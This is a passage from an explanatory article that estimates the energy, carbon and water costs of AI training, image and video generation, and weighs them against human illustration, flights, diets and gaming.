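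At 1.14 grams each, about 18 billion replies would emit as much as the training did. After one billion replies, the training share would be 20.4 grams per reply, making the full figure nearly 19 times the marginal one. After 100 billion, the share would be only 0.2 grams. Mistral AI therefore wants companies to track the ratio of inference to total impact, but would leave publishing it optional. The calculation is uncertain because the company describes the large totals as the footprint of training "after 18 months of usage", which could mean that they already include some replies.

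### How much research counts as training?

Before the final training run, developers try many designs they never release. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues obtained the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, for *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). The final runs took less than 4% of the computing. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and 11% went on safety analyses and on ablation studies, which change one part of a model to see whether it matters.

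The whole project used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It caused emissions of 319 tonnes of CO2e, depleted resources equivalent to 8 kilograms of antimony, and consumed about 19 million litres of water. An assessment of the final runs alone would have missed more than 95% of this.

Moshi is an extreme case, because Kyutai was a new laboratory building an unusual kind of model. For the more conventional language model inside Moshi, the final training run took about 15% of the computing. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite 31% for BLOOM, an earlier open model, and 18% for a recent generation of the OLMo models. If final runs made up 15% to 31% of the work on Stable Diffusion, including the research would raise the 0.41 Wh per image to between 1.3 and 2.7 Wh. This rough range is comparable to the electricity that many models use to make an image.

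In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) used a much narrower boundary. They followed a French specification for frugal AI and counted only the documented training campaign, excluding failed runs and earlier experiments. Lucie has seven billion parameters, the same as Moshi's main model. Training Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours, which at 36.7 grams of CO2e per GPU-hour comes to 21.1 tonnes.

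Moshi's footprint is 15 times as large, but its development used only 5.7 times as many GPU-hours. The rest of the difference comes from the footprint of each GPU-hour, which works out at about 98 grams for Moshi. Both teams assessed Nvidia H100 chips in France, but they made different choices:

- López-Rauhut and colleagues had no electricity readings and assumed that the chips ran at close to full power, which gives about 1.6 kWh per GPU-hour for the whole data centre. Léobet and colleagues used metered consumption, which gives 0.9 kWh.
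- For French electricity in 2024, the Moshi study uses 41 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and the Lucie study 21.7 grams.
- The Moshi team spread the manufacture of servers over four years, with the equipment in use 60% of the time. The Lucie team spread it over ten years, because the computing centre moves old servers to lighter work instead of scrapping them.

The metered figure is better evidence than an assumption about power, and López-Rauhut and colleagues acknowledge that the power they assumed may be too high for debugging and early experiments. The right lifetime is harder to establish because nobody yet knows how long today's AI servers will stay in use.

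### Making the chips

Emissions from making one Nvidia workstation card rose from about 50 kilograms of CO2e in 2013 to around 200 kilograms for recent models, largely because cards now carry far more memory. These figures come from *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, in which Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) modelled 174 cards from the sizes of their processors and memory. Metal depletion per card stayed roughly level. For the H100, the researchers estimate 225 kilograms of CO2e, including 176 from the memory. Nvidia's own figure is 164 kilograms, including 68 from the memory.

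The same study estimates that manufacturing the AI cards Nvidia sold from late 2023 to late 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes of CO2e, within a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. An H100 that works 60% of the time for four years runs for about 21,000 hours, so its 225 kilograms of manufacturing emissions come to 10.7 grams per hour of use. A picture that occupies the chip for 36 seconds therefore accounts for a tiny share, 0.11 grams.

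The 0.11 grams from making the card is a proportionally larger addition where electricity generation emits less carbon. At 700 watts, the chip uses 7 Wh in those 36 seconds. Generating that electricity on the average American grid in 2024, at 384 grams per kilowatt-hour, emits 2.7 grams, and making the card adds 4%. At 41 grams per kilowatt-hour, the Moshi team's figure for France, it emits 0.29 grams, and making the card adds 37%.

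The card is also only part of the hardware. In the Lucie assessment, making the computing centre's equipment emitted 2,169 tonnes, of which GPUs account for about 239, data storage for 541 and the cooling system for 612. Manufacturing makes up 46% of the yearly carbon, and would make up about 58% if the servers lasted only four years.

An estimate based on electricity alone is nearly complete for servers on a carbon-heavy grid but misses much of the total on a clean one. Manufacturing accounted for a third of Moshi's 319 tonnes of emissions. If Kyutai had used average American electricity, the total would have been about 2,100 tonnes, and manufacturing would have made up only 5% of it.

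### Whose electricity?

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for reporting emissions, companies can choose between two methods of converting electricity use into carbon emissions, both described in *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (2026). The location-based method multiplies a company's consumption by the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method uses the electricity the company has contracted to buy, including certificates from renewable generators. A company can therefore lower its market-based emissions while its machines still run on a coal-heavy grid.

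Elsworth and colleagues chose the market-based method for Google's median text prompt, which gives a total of 0.033 grams of CO2 equivalent, including hardware. The location-based method gives a total of 0.093 grams, 2.8 times as much.

The choice of accounting method also affects trends. Google's market-based figure fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024, from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. About half of that drop came from buying more clean energy and half from lower average emissions on the grids that supplied the company. The location-based figure, which reflects only the grids, fell by 6%, from 366 to 345 grams. Elsworth and colleagues report a 44-fold cut in emissions per prompt over a year. By the location-based method, the cut would be about 35-fold, nearly all of it from efficiency.

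Mistral AI used the location-based method, so its 1.14 grams per reply should be compared with Google's 0.093 grams, not the published 0.03. This reduces the gap from about 35-fold to 12-fold. Differences in the models, reply lengths or hardware could explain the rest, but neither company has published enough to separate these effects.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for businesses that buy AI services, recommends reporting both figures, because the market-based one rewards suppliers for buying cleaner power. The location-based figure is safer for judging a single caricature, since it does not depend on whether a certificate led anyone to build a wind farm. But it is still an average, and the effect of one extra request depends on which power station increases its output in response. To estimate that effect, analysts need a third measure, marginal emissions.

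### Water at the data centre and the power station

Data centres consume water directly when they evaporate it for cooling, and indirectly because many power stations evaporate water to produce electricity. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers only the cooling water. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the energy used by the computers, excluding overhead, by Google's average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour.

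TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* criticised Google for leaving out indirect water use, which the article described as the larger part. A rough calculation supports this. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that generating American electricity consumes 2.30 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so a 0.24 Wh query takes another 0.55 millilitres. That brings the total to 0.81 millilitres, which is about three times the published figure but still only about 16 drops.

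| What the estimate counts | Median Gemini text prompt |
|---|---|
| Carbon, market-based, with hardware | 0.033 g |
| Carbon, location-based, with hardware | 0.093 g |
| Water for cooling the data centre | 0.26 ml |
| Water for cooling and for average US electricity | 0.81 ml |

Indirect water use is also the less certain part. For French electricity, López-Rauhut and colleagues calculate 3.34 litres per kilowatt-hour, whereas Léobet and colleagues cite 0.86 litres from EDF, the main French electricity company. The Lucie team reports 76 cubic metres of water consumed on site but leaves out the water consumed by power stations. Training Lucie used about 520 megawatt-hours, so the omitted water would be roughly 450 cubic metres by EDF's figure or 1,700 by López-Rauhut and colleagues' figure, which is most of the total in either case.

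Low-carbon electricity can need more water because nuclear and hydroelectric plants consume a lot of it. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated that developing Moshi in Poland, which relies on coal and gas, would have cut the water consumed in operation by almost two-thirds but raised operational carbon 15-fold. Cooling involves a similar trade-off. Google plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce, which should bring direct water use there close to zero. But it uses water at other sites because this reduces the energy needed for cooling, so an air-cooled site may use more electricity and therefore cause more water to be consumed at the power station. These totals also don't account for local scarcity, which makes a litre matter more in a dry region than in a wet one.

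### What the assessments leave out

None of these assessments includes the full environmental impact of producing the training data. Berthelot and colleagues considered the process too opaque to analyse. López-Rauhut and colleagues lacked the details to include the collection, processing and storage of Moshi's data. Léobet and colleagues counted one step, the conversion of Lucie's text into tokens, which emitted about 15 kilograms of CO2e, less than a thousandth of the total.

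That small figure covers only a computer's work on finished text. Writers, illustrators and photographers also used equipment and studios, and travelled, to make the work the models learned from. Most of them made it for other audiences, so analysts would need a rule for how much of that footprint to assign to the AI model. A picture commissioned for training could count in full, while a holiday photograph that a company later copied might count for almost nothing.

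Making chips takes large amounts of ultrapure water, but López-Rauhut and colleagues did not feel able to estimate it for individual components. They also left out hardware disposal for lack of reliable data. None of the four assessments of AI models covers toxic pollution or harm to wildlife. *BIRDS* (2026) begins to address harm to wildlife for language models by estimating the species lost over time to pollutants that acidify soil or poison water.

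The Stable Diffusion assessment counts the device of the person who makes the picture but not the devices of the people who later see it. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video services, includes training, generation and storage but excludes delivery and playback. These omissions matter for memes and joke clips, because a clip that a million people watch takes up far more screen time than its maker spent on it. Viewers would have spent much of that time on other clips anyway, so only the extra viewing would count as a consequence of making this one.

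The largest gap is in coverage. *Generative AI* (2026), a report from Arcep, the French communications regulator, finds that no environmental information is available for 84% of AI models. The only image generator among the four assessments is a 2022 model that made 512-by-512-pixel pictures. Its figure of 3.1 grams per image applies only to that service in that year, and today's image generators could be well above or below it.

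## What should the cost of an AI-made image be compared with?

The fairest comparison for an AI-made image is whatever its maker would have done without the tool. If she would have posted nothing, all of the electricity used to make the image is extra. If she would have spent an hour in an editing program, the AI image probably uses less electricity. People also compare AI images with flights, dinners and video games, but those comparisons are better suited to deciding where to cut emissions first or whether a critic is being consistent.

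### Four things she might have done instead

In the example of the medieval king, someone generates four versions of a picture and keeps one. The kept picture took about 2.5 Wh at the data centre on a middle estimate and 29 Wh on a high one. She also uses a computer while she writes prompts and chooses a picture. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, equates 0.24 Wh with 17 seconds of laptop use, which implies that a laptop draws about 50 watts. Five minutes at that rate adds 4.2 Wh, bringing the totals to 6.7 and 33 Wh.

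*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a commissioned drawing takes 3.2 hours of work on a 75-watt laptop or a 200-watt desktop computer.

| Without the AI tool, she would have | Electricity for that (Wh) | Effect of using AI instead (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Made no image, but left the laptop on for the five minutes | 4.2 | 2.5 to 29 more |
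| Captioned an existing meme template in five minutes | 4.2 | 2.5 to 29 more |
| Worked in an editing program for an hour | 50 | 17 to 43 less |
| Commissioned a drawing made on a computer | 240–640 | 210 to 630 less |

Compared with slower methods, whether an AI picture saves electricity depends on how much laptop time it saves. A 50-watt laptop runs for three minutes on 2.5 Wh and for 35 minutes on 29 Wh. A picture that saves more time than that saves electricity, provided she then closes the laptop instead of, for example, watching films on it.

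The comparison favours the template more when people caption it on a phone. Ritchie's figures imply that a full phone charge is about 12 Wh. If a charge lasts ten hours of use, the phone draws 1.2 watts, and the 2.5 Wh for the AI picture would run it for about two hours, which is longer than most people spend captioning a template.

Some commissioned pictures take only minutes and almost no electricity. Darren Blomfield draws a caricature in black ink in five minutes, which uses less energy than the AI picture unless someone has to travel for it. Masley equates the 0.28 grams of CO2 from a ChatGPT prompt with driving four feet, so a one-mile drive to the cartoonist would emit about 370 grams. At the high estimate of 29 Wh, the AI picture would emit about 11 grams on the average American grid.

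### An illustrator's carbon footprint

Tomlinson and colleagues reached a much more dramatic result than the table above. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration. To get the human figure, they divided a resident's total yearly emissions by the number of hours in a year and multiplied by the time the work takes. For an American illustrator, that is:

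15,000 kg ÷ 8,760 hours × 3.2 hours = about 5.5 kg

For an illustrator in India, where emissions average 1.9 tonnes per person a year, the estimate is 690 grams for 3.2 hours of work. The hours were calculated by dividing the average price of an illustration, $200, by illustrators' average hourly rate, $62.50.

The researchers had little data on the AI side. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had said that an image took perhaps 5,000, 10,000 or 50,000 trillion operations. They used the highest number, at which an image would occupy one GPU for 40 seconds, use about 4.5 Wh and emit 1.9 grams. For DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, they reused their estimate for a ChatGPT text query, 2.2 grams. That is a poor basis, because DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, which works quite differently from a chatbot. Still, 4.5 Wh is slightly above the highest median that Bertazzini and colleagues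 later measured for open image models, so the AI figure is probably not much too low for a single image.

The human figure is much harder to defend. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, Stefan Pauliuk points out that a person's yearly footprint includes holiday travel, home heating and public services, which drawing does not cause. He accepts the method for food, but for buildings and other infrastructure he would count only the office space the work uses. In VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?*, Sasha Luccioni, co-author of the phone-charge comparison, made a similar objection to an earlier draft of the study, that nobody can attribute a person's whole footprint to their profession. If a client cancels a commission and uses Midjourney, the illustrator still eats dinner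 and heats her flat, so nearly all of the 5.5 kilograms is emitted anyway.

The method also treats the two sides differently, because its headline ratios leave out the footprint of the person using the AI. Tomlinson and colleagues say that an American who spends a minute writing a query and a few seconds waiting for the reply has a footprint of 30 grams in that time, about 15 times that of the AI. Adding those 30 grams to the Midjourney image would cut the ratio from 2,900 to about 170.

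Pauliuk also objects that one AI image rarely replaces one drawing, because people generate several and choose among them. *The Unbearable Lightness of Prompting* (Lupetti, Cavallin and Murray-Rust, 2025) reports that 49 students at a two-day design workshop in San Marino in 2023 made 10,470 images with Midjourney and put 512 of them, roughly one in 20, on the shared board. Students doing exercises probably generate more images for each one they choose than someone making a joke does.

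The table below shows how much the ratio depends on these choices. It uses 2.2 grams for each AI image. The second row takes 3.5 kilograms per worker per day from *MADP* (2026), a study of automated invoice processing, and spreads it over an eight-hour day. That figure includes commuting, office heating and cooling, and equipment.

| What counts as the illustrator's emissions | Grams of CO2e in 3.2 hours | Ratio to one AI image | Ratio to 20 AI images |
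|---|---|---|---|
| Everything an average American emits | 5,500 | 2,500 | 125 |
| Office, equipment and commuting | 1,400 | 640 | 32 |
| Desktop computer only | 280 | 130 | 6 |
| Laptop only | 100 | 45 | 2 |

For a single commission, the computer rows best approximate the emissions that would change, because the office and the commute would mostly continue. On that basis, a three-hour digital illustration still emits roughly 2 to 130 times as much as an AI-made image.

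Later the same year, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) compared a 500-word page written by an American with one written by Llama 3 70B, an open language model. For carbon, it counted only the writer's share of electricity-related emissions, and for energy and water, only the writer's share of home use. The human-to-AI ratio for carbon fell to 53, and the ratios were 44 for energy and 40 for water. For a writer in India, the ratios were 13 for carbon, 3.4 for energy and 9.1 for water. The paper did not re-estimate illustrations.

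The new AI figure may be too high. Ren and colleagues estimate that a page takes about 20 Wh, some 60 times the median that Oviedo and colleagues give for a typical query to a large model. With a current estimate, the human-to-AI ratio could be large again, even with a narrower human footprint.

Ren and colleagues also defend counting a worker's whole environmental footprint. They argue that an employer rents part of someone's life but pays a salary that supports all of it, and that environmental accounts should follow the same rule. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for existing emissions. It does not show that emissions fall when the employer buys software instead, unless the worker loses so much income that she consumes less, and few people would call that an environmental benefit. The argument also has little bearing on a meme that someone makes at home without pay.

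### Replacing pictures or adding them

All these ratios assume substitution, meaning that the AI image takes the place of another picture. The alternative is addition, where nobody would otherwise have made a picture at all. For a group of users, the average effect depends on the mix:

change per picture = data-centre electricity − (share that replace other work × electricity saved each time)

If a picture would otherwise take an hour of editing, making it in five minutes with the AI tool saves 55 minutes of laptop use, or about 46 Wh. At 2.5 Wh per kept picture, a group of pictures breaks even on energy if about one in 18 replaces an hour of editing. At 29 Wh, nearly two in three would have to. So AI images need not increase energy use overall, even if most of them don't replace any editing, as long as the model is efficient and people really do switch off their laptops.

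For memes, the share is probably small. The caricature trend spread because anyone could join in with one sentence and no skill. Most of those people had not previously commissioned portraits or spent evenings editing images. Exceptions include someone who always makes a comic birthday card for a friend and now does it faster. None of the studies above asked users what they would have done otherwise, so this is a judgement based on the circumstances.

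Even in professional design, AI images often add to existing work rather than replace it. Lupetti and colleagues cite a talk by Patrik Schumacher, who runs Zaha Hadid Architects, saying that about 10% of the firm's AI output moves on to 3D modelling. The firm still has to model and render those designs. In the San Marino workshop, the researchers estimated that image generation used 50 Wh per student per hour, about as much as an efficient laptop. The students would have had their laptops open either way, so by that estimate, generating images roughly doubled the electricity from their computer use. The researchers' figure of 2.9 Wh per image comes from older measurements.

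Ren and colleagues call a straightforward replacement of people by AI "improbable". Cheaper production can also raise total energy use, a form of rebound effect known as Jevons' paradox. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply this idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. Marginal Revolution's *How carbon-emitting is AI?* (2024), a response to Tomlinson and colleagues, likewise argues that much of AI's potential to emit carbon lies in the extra activity and queries it makes possible. The ratio of 2,900 to one does not apply to a picture that has no human-made counterpart.

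### Small beside flights and dinners

If most AI memes are additions, their defenders need an argument that does not rely on savings. Masley and Ritchie argue that the addition is too small to matter beside the rest of a person's footprint. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* (May 2025), Ritchie assumed a deliberately high 3 grams of CO2 per text query. At that rate, ten queries a day for a year would emit 11 kilograms, or 0.16% of the average British footprint of 7 tonnes. Changes to diet, cars, home heating and flights can save tonnes. She wrote that she had felt guilty about using AI but stopped worrying after looking at the data.

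Masley estimates that skipping one flight to Europe saves as much in emissions as avoiding 10 million prompts, and that his vegan diet saves as much each year as avoiding a million. At his figure of 0.28 grams per prompt, those savings come to 2.8 tonnes and 280 kilograms. He also estimates that 1,000 "goofy" prompts over a year use as much energy as running a clothes dryer for three minutes.

Both writers worked mainly from figures for text. Masley extends his argument to images using an estimate of about 1.22 Wh per prompt, which has large error bars. Ritchie accepted in May that images use about as much energy as text, but in August she was "still a bit sceptical". Even the higher measurements for open models are too small to justify the complaint, though. Britain generates about 12,000 Wh of electricity per person per day, on Ritchie's figures. Even at 29 Wh, a kept picture uses 0.24%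 of that, and about 250,000 such pictures would match the emissions of Masley's flight.

Estimates of the energy used to make a five-second video clip, allowing for four attempts, range from 15 Wh to 2,900 Wh. At the low end, a clip uses no more energy than a picture. At the high end, it uses almost a quarter of a Briton's daily share of electricity, and making one every day for a year would emit about 400 kilograms of CO2 on the average American grid, more than Masley's diet saves. Ritchie herself excluded video, warning that someone who generates a lot of it could have a substantial footprint.

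Another of Masley's arguments is also weaker for images and video than for text. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, he calculates that reading 1,000 replies of 100 words would take six and a half hours, during which the reader could not be driving or shopping. At 0.3 Wh each, the replies use 300 Wh, an average of 46 watts over that time, slightly less than a laptop. But people can look at a picture in a second. Someone who makes one image a minute, at the high estimate of about 7 Wh per image, uses about 430 watts. With video, a user can start several clips and go for a drive while they render.

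### When a comparison excuses an act

Masley's critics say that pointing at flights changes the subject. Belshaw writes in *Oh I’m using more energy* that "the whole thing is whataboutism", meaning that Masley answers a criticism by pointing to something worse. Some of Belshaw's reasons are weak. He repeats the claim that making an image uses as much energy as a full phone charge, which its own authors revised, and he opens with Masley's job at an effective altruism group, which is irrelevant to the numbers. His point about frequency is better, since a chart that compares one prompt with one app download misleads if people download an app once a month and prompt a chatbot all day. Ritchie's calculation addresses this objection by counting ten queries a day for a year.

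Belshaw mainly blames companies that push AI into every product, and he thinks governments should regulate them. He disagrees with Masley less than he suggests, since both think blaming users is a poor strategy. But his argument does show that no personal comparison can settle whether the wider build-out of data centres is harmful.

Comparing a small harm with a larger one can show where to direct effort first, but it becomes whataboutism when it is used to excuse the small harm. Suppose a man drops a sweet wrapper in a park and points out that a factory upstream dumps tonnes of waste. An inspector should visit the factory first, but the factory's waste doesn't make it acceptable for the man to litter.

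Flights and beef play this role in the AI debate. Ritchie mostly uses them to rank priorities. She says that people who fret over a few queries while eating a burger and driving a petrol car will make no progress. She also says that small steps such as recycling and changing light bulbs are "worth doing", as long as they do not displace larger ones. By that standard, the tiny footprint of a caricature makes avoiding one a low priority, but does not show that making one is justified. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) likewise sees little sense in discouraging ChatGPT use on environmental grounds, which is a judgement about policy priorities.

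A comparison is more useful when the critic already accepts the other act, because it then tests the principle behind the complaint instead of distracting from it. Masley imagines someone who sets a microwave to four minutes for food that needs three minutes and 42 seconds. The extra 18 seconds use as much energy as about 20 text prompts, and nobody thinks the cook has done wrong. A critic who accepts that waste needs to explain why using the same amount of energy on prompts is unacceptable.

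Comparison can also excuse an act when it replaces the activity it is compared with. A picture that replaces three hours at a desktop computer lowers total resource use, which directly answers the resource complaint. A cancelled flight is different, because someone could cancel it without making the picture. Masley notes that the savings from his diet outweigh a lifetime of prompts. That matters if the aim is to keep a personal footprint under some limit, but he could keep the diet and skip the prompts too.

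### Games and television

Gaming and streaming are fairer comparisons than flights because they also use electricity for amusement. The University of Southampton's *Impacts of GenAI on the environment* advises its readers to consider AI alongside both. Masley's figures put a games console at 180 to 200 watts, and Ritchie's imply about 96 watts for a television. These figures cover only the device at home, so a full comparison would also include the electricity that streaming uses in the network and the data centre.

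| One hour of | Electricity (Wh) | Kept AI pictures at 2.5 Wh | Kept AI pictures at 29 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on a console | 180–200 | 72–80 | 6–7 |
| Watching television | 96 | 38 | 3 |

Someone who plays on a console for an hour every evening therefore uses more electricity than a friend who makes half a dozen AI caricatures a day, even on the high estimate. If he calls her pictures a waste of energy and his game a harmless hobby, he is applying two standards. The result reverses if she often generates video, because four attempts at a joke clip with the most demanding model use as much electricity as about 15 hours on the console.

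He might answer that an hour of play gives an hour of enjoyment, while a caricature gives a minute. The console uses about 3 Wh per minute of enjoyment. A picture that amuses one person for a minute uses about the same at the low estimate of 2.5 Wh, and about ten times as much at the high estimate of 29 Wh. If ten friends each enjoy the picture for a minute, the high estimate also works out to about 3 Wh per minute, not counting the electricity their phones use.

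The test can expose a double standard, but it can't settle which of the two judgements a person should change. Lupetti and colleagues called the same comparison with gaming and streaming valid, but it did not reassure them, because universities are already struggling to cut their energy use. A person who objects to both idle gaming and idle image-making passes the test. So does someone who objects only to AI and can name a relevant difference, such as that a console runs on spare household capacity while data centres compete for scarce grid connections. The Bennett School describes such a conflict in Norway, where the chief executive of the ammunition maker Nammo blamed "the storage of cat videos" after a data centre serving TikTok took the surplus electricity the company needed to expand a plant.

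## How much do trivial uses add up to, and who bears the effects?

Making all the clips from specialised AI video services takes about 0.15% of the electricity that the world's data centres use. Rough totals for AI pictures and ChatGPT's text traffic are similar in size, so casual use explains little of the expansion of data centres so far. Video could account for a noticeable part of that expansion by 2030 if people make more clips and the clips get longer and sharper. The resulting warming affects the whole world, while air pollution, water shortages and higher bills affect people near particular sites, which users can rarely identify.

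### Counting the world's AI videos

Few companies publish how many clips people make with their tools, so *Measured from the feed*, a November 2026 study by Tristan Coignion and colleagues, began by counting them. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had a feed that listed every public video. The researchers crawled it for 54 days between February and April 2026 and recorded 3.3 million videos, a rate of 22 million a year. OpenAI closed Sora's website and app shortly afterwards. HeyGen, another video service, displayed a running total of videos, including private ones, on its homepage. Over 90 days, the total rose by an average of 304,000 a day, a rate of 111 million a year.

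Together these two services account for only 2% of the study's total. The rest comes from announcements by six other providers, which the researchers converted into yearly rates:

| Service | Videos per year (millions) |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 3,800 |
| Veo in Flow (Google) | 660 |
| Higgsfield | 560 |
| MiniMax | 430 |
| Kling | 360 |
| Vidu | 267 |
| HeyGen, measured | 111 |
| Sora, measured, public videos only | 22 |

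The sum is about 6.2 billion. The researchers set an upper limit of 9.5 billion to allow for services that disclose little or nothing, such as ByteDance's Seedance.

Grok Imagine supplies about 60% of the observed volume, so the total depends heavily on how you interpret xAI's announcement. The company reported 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, with about four variations per prompt. Coignion and colleagues divided by four to estimate the number of finished videos, but generating the discarded variations uses energy too. Counting every clip would nearly triple the observed total, to about 17.6 billion a year. Grok's clips may also take less energy than the study assumes, since it applies the same energy rate to every provider's output.

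That rate is based on chip measurements that Delavande and colleagues made on the open model WAN2.1. The researchers scaled these down to match an outside estimate of 102 Wh for an eight-second clip from Seedance 1.5, a commercial model. In Sora's feed, 76% of clips lasted only five seconds and 80% were only 480 pixels high, which brings the average down to 24.4 Wh of chip energy per clip.

The researchers then ran the model 10,000 times with varying inputs. The median result for 2026 is 7.16 billion videos, 724 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity and 124.3 kilotonnes of CO2e, about as much as 17,800 average Britons emit in a year. The electricity figure is fairly stable, with 90% of the runs between 477 and 1,161 GWh. The emissions vary more widely, from 24 to 409 kilotonnes, because nobody outside the companies knows which power grids the services use. The study assumes European grids.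 On the average American grid, generating the electricity alone would emit about 278 kilotonnes.

Dividing 724 GWh by 7.16 billion videos gives about 100 Wh per video, four times the chip energy. A third of the 100 Wh is for training, which is the weakest part of the estimate because it assumes 20 to 40 training runs a year and scales up the energy from a few small open models. The remaining 67 Wh or so covers the active chip, idle chips, the rest of the server and the building. For someone deciding whether to make one more clip, 67 Wh is the better guide, since the training will happen either way.

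The study's 724 GWh covers professional and trivial clips together, and no one has measured the split. People also use AI video for advertising, teaching and propaganda, and Netflix has reported using generative AI in the production of about 300 titles. People generate about as many AI videos as they upload to YouTube, but the AI videos average 6.5 seconds, so they amount to only 1% as much footage.

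### Three paths to 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the usual source for data centres' total electricity use. Its publication *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485,000 GWh, for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's report *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI video in 2026 amounts to 0.15% of the 2025 total, or 0.24% at the top of the study's range.

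Coignion and colleagues model three scenarios in which software improvements cut the energy per clip by about 10% a year, chips spend less time idle, and services replace their H100 chips with the more efficient B200.

- **Usage stagnation** freezes the number, length and resolution of videos, as well as the energy of each training run.
- **The Reference scenario** doubles the number of videos in each of the next three years and adds 60% in 2030. Clips also become longer and sharper, and the energy of each training run grows by 15% a year.
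- **Mass adoption** has the same changes in quality, but the number of videos grows 60-fold.

| In 2030 | Usage stagnation | Reference | Mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos (billions) | 7.16 | 91.7 | 429.8 |
| Chip energy per video (Wh) | 10.2 | 214 | 214 |
| Electricity (TWh) | 0.44 | 53.6 | 249.6 |
| CO2e (million tonnes) | 0.07 | 9.2 | 42.9 |
| Share of 1,000 TWh | 0.04% | 5.4% | 25% |

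In the Reference scenario, the number of videos rises 13-fold but the electricity used rises 74-fold. Most of the difference comes from higher quality, because the energy needed for a clip grows almost with the square of its length and pixel count. If people made joke clips longer and sharper, that would therefore raise electricity use more than the same percentage increase in the number of people making them.

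The researchers call the Reference scenario a lower bound on demand, noting that the amount of text Google's AI products process each month grew about 330-fold between May 2024 and May 2026. But video costs much more to serve than text, and the researchers also take Sora's closure as a sign that use can shrink quickly. Growth could therefore be slower than a doubling every year.

The study's efficiency assumption also looks pessimistic. In the model, commercial services need 28% of the energy of an unoptimised research setup in 2026 and 18% in 2030. By the study's own figures, Google's Veo 3 already needs only 8%. But even if efficiency improved by 30% a year, which would make the average service more efficient by 2030 than Veo 3 is now, emissions that year would still be 27.5 times those of 2026. Keeping emissions flat would require improvements of about 75% a year.

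The share of data-centre electricity is negligible now and could be anything from negligible to very large in four years. A quarter is hard to reconcile with the supply of chips, which the model ignores. Five per cent is more plausible, but it still depends on people wanting 13 times as many clips.

### How many pictures?

No comparable count exists for images. The most detailed attempt, Utz and DiPaola's *Climate Implications of Diffusion-based Generative Visual AI Systems and their Mass Adoption* (2023), dates from the first boom in image generators. It estimated that people making AI art used between 1.92 and 9.29 TWh of electricity a year, as much as Mauritania at the low end and Kenya at the high end.

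The estimate rests on a six-day survey in seven Facebook groups devoted to AI art, which drew 42 replies. The most common answer for weekly output was "over 1000" images, the highest option available. Some respondents mentioned scripts that made hundreds or thousands of pictures in a day. Utz and DiPaola therefore assumed that the average user made 2,000 images a week. In their own test, a high-end graphics card drew 350 watts and took 20 seconds per picture, which comes to 1.94 Wh each. At that speed, 2,000 images a week take about an hour and a half a day. They multiplied the energy used per user by Stable Diffusion's 10 million daily users to get 1.92 TWh, and by 48.5 million users of several services to get 9.29 TWh.

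Utz and DiPaola give an average of more than 1,500 images a week per user. The figure comes from a second study, separate from the Facebook survey and then still under review. They asked users how they felt about research on AI and the climate, and also used the study to check the first paper's assumptions.

The figure of 1.94 Wh per picture agrees well with newer measurements, but the number of pictures does not fit Utz and DiPaola's other evidence. Ten million people making 285 images each a day would produce 2.85 billion, but the paper also cites a widely repeated estimate, which Utz and DiPaola could not confirm, that four leading services together produced 20 million a day. OpenAI reported 3 million users and 4 million images a day for DALL-E 2, or about nine images per user per week. The 48.5 million "users" also include everyone who had downloaded an app or joined a server. At 20 million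 images a day, the year's electricity would be about 14 GWh, less than a hundredth of the paper's lower estimate.

The survey is more useful for describing enthusiasts. About half the respondents needed more than 50 attempts to get a picture they liked. Only 14% were professionals, and 38% made pictures mainly to entertain themselves. In polls on Midjourney's server, 98% of 568 respondents had never shared their images, although 35% of 3,203 had used some in their profession. One survey respondent reported making more than 5,000 pictures a night. A card like the one in the test would use 2.8 kWh in eight hours, nearly a quarter of the electricity that Britain generates per person per day. A hobby like that uses far more electricity than making one caricature, even though both are low-stakes.

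Any current total for images depends on an assumption about use. If 900 million people, roughly the number of ChatGPT's weekly users, each kept one AI picture a week, they would use 117 GWh a year at 2.5 Wh per kept picture, including the failed attempts. At the high estimate of 29 Wh, they would use 1,357 GWh, nearly twice the figure for all AI video.

### The footprint of the Ghibli trend

One study puts a number on a single fashion. Kausar, Latif and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI*, estimated that the Ghibli-style pictures used 4,309 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted 2,068 tonnes of CO2. Their method, called G-TRACE, multiplies a number of images by the energy for each:

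25.8 million images × 0.167 kWh = about 4,309 MWh

The images are posts tagged with hashtags such as #ghibli between May 2024 and May 2025. OpenAI's image generator came out in late March 2025, so most of that period precedes the trend. People also use #ghibli for film stills, merchandise and their own drawings. The #ghibli tag had 24.3 million posts on six platforms, whereas #ghiblitrend had about 166,000. The count also misses pictures that people kept private or posted without a tag. The true number of images could therefore be much higher or lower.

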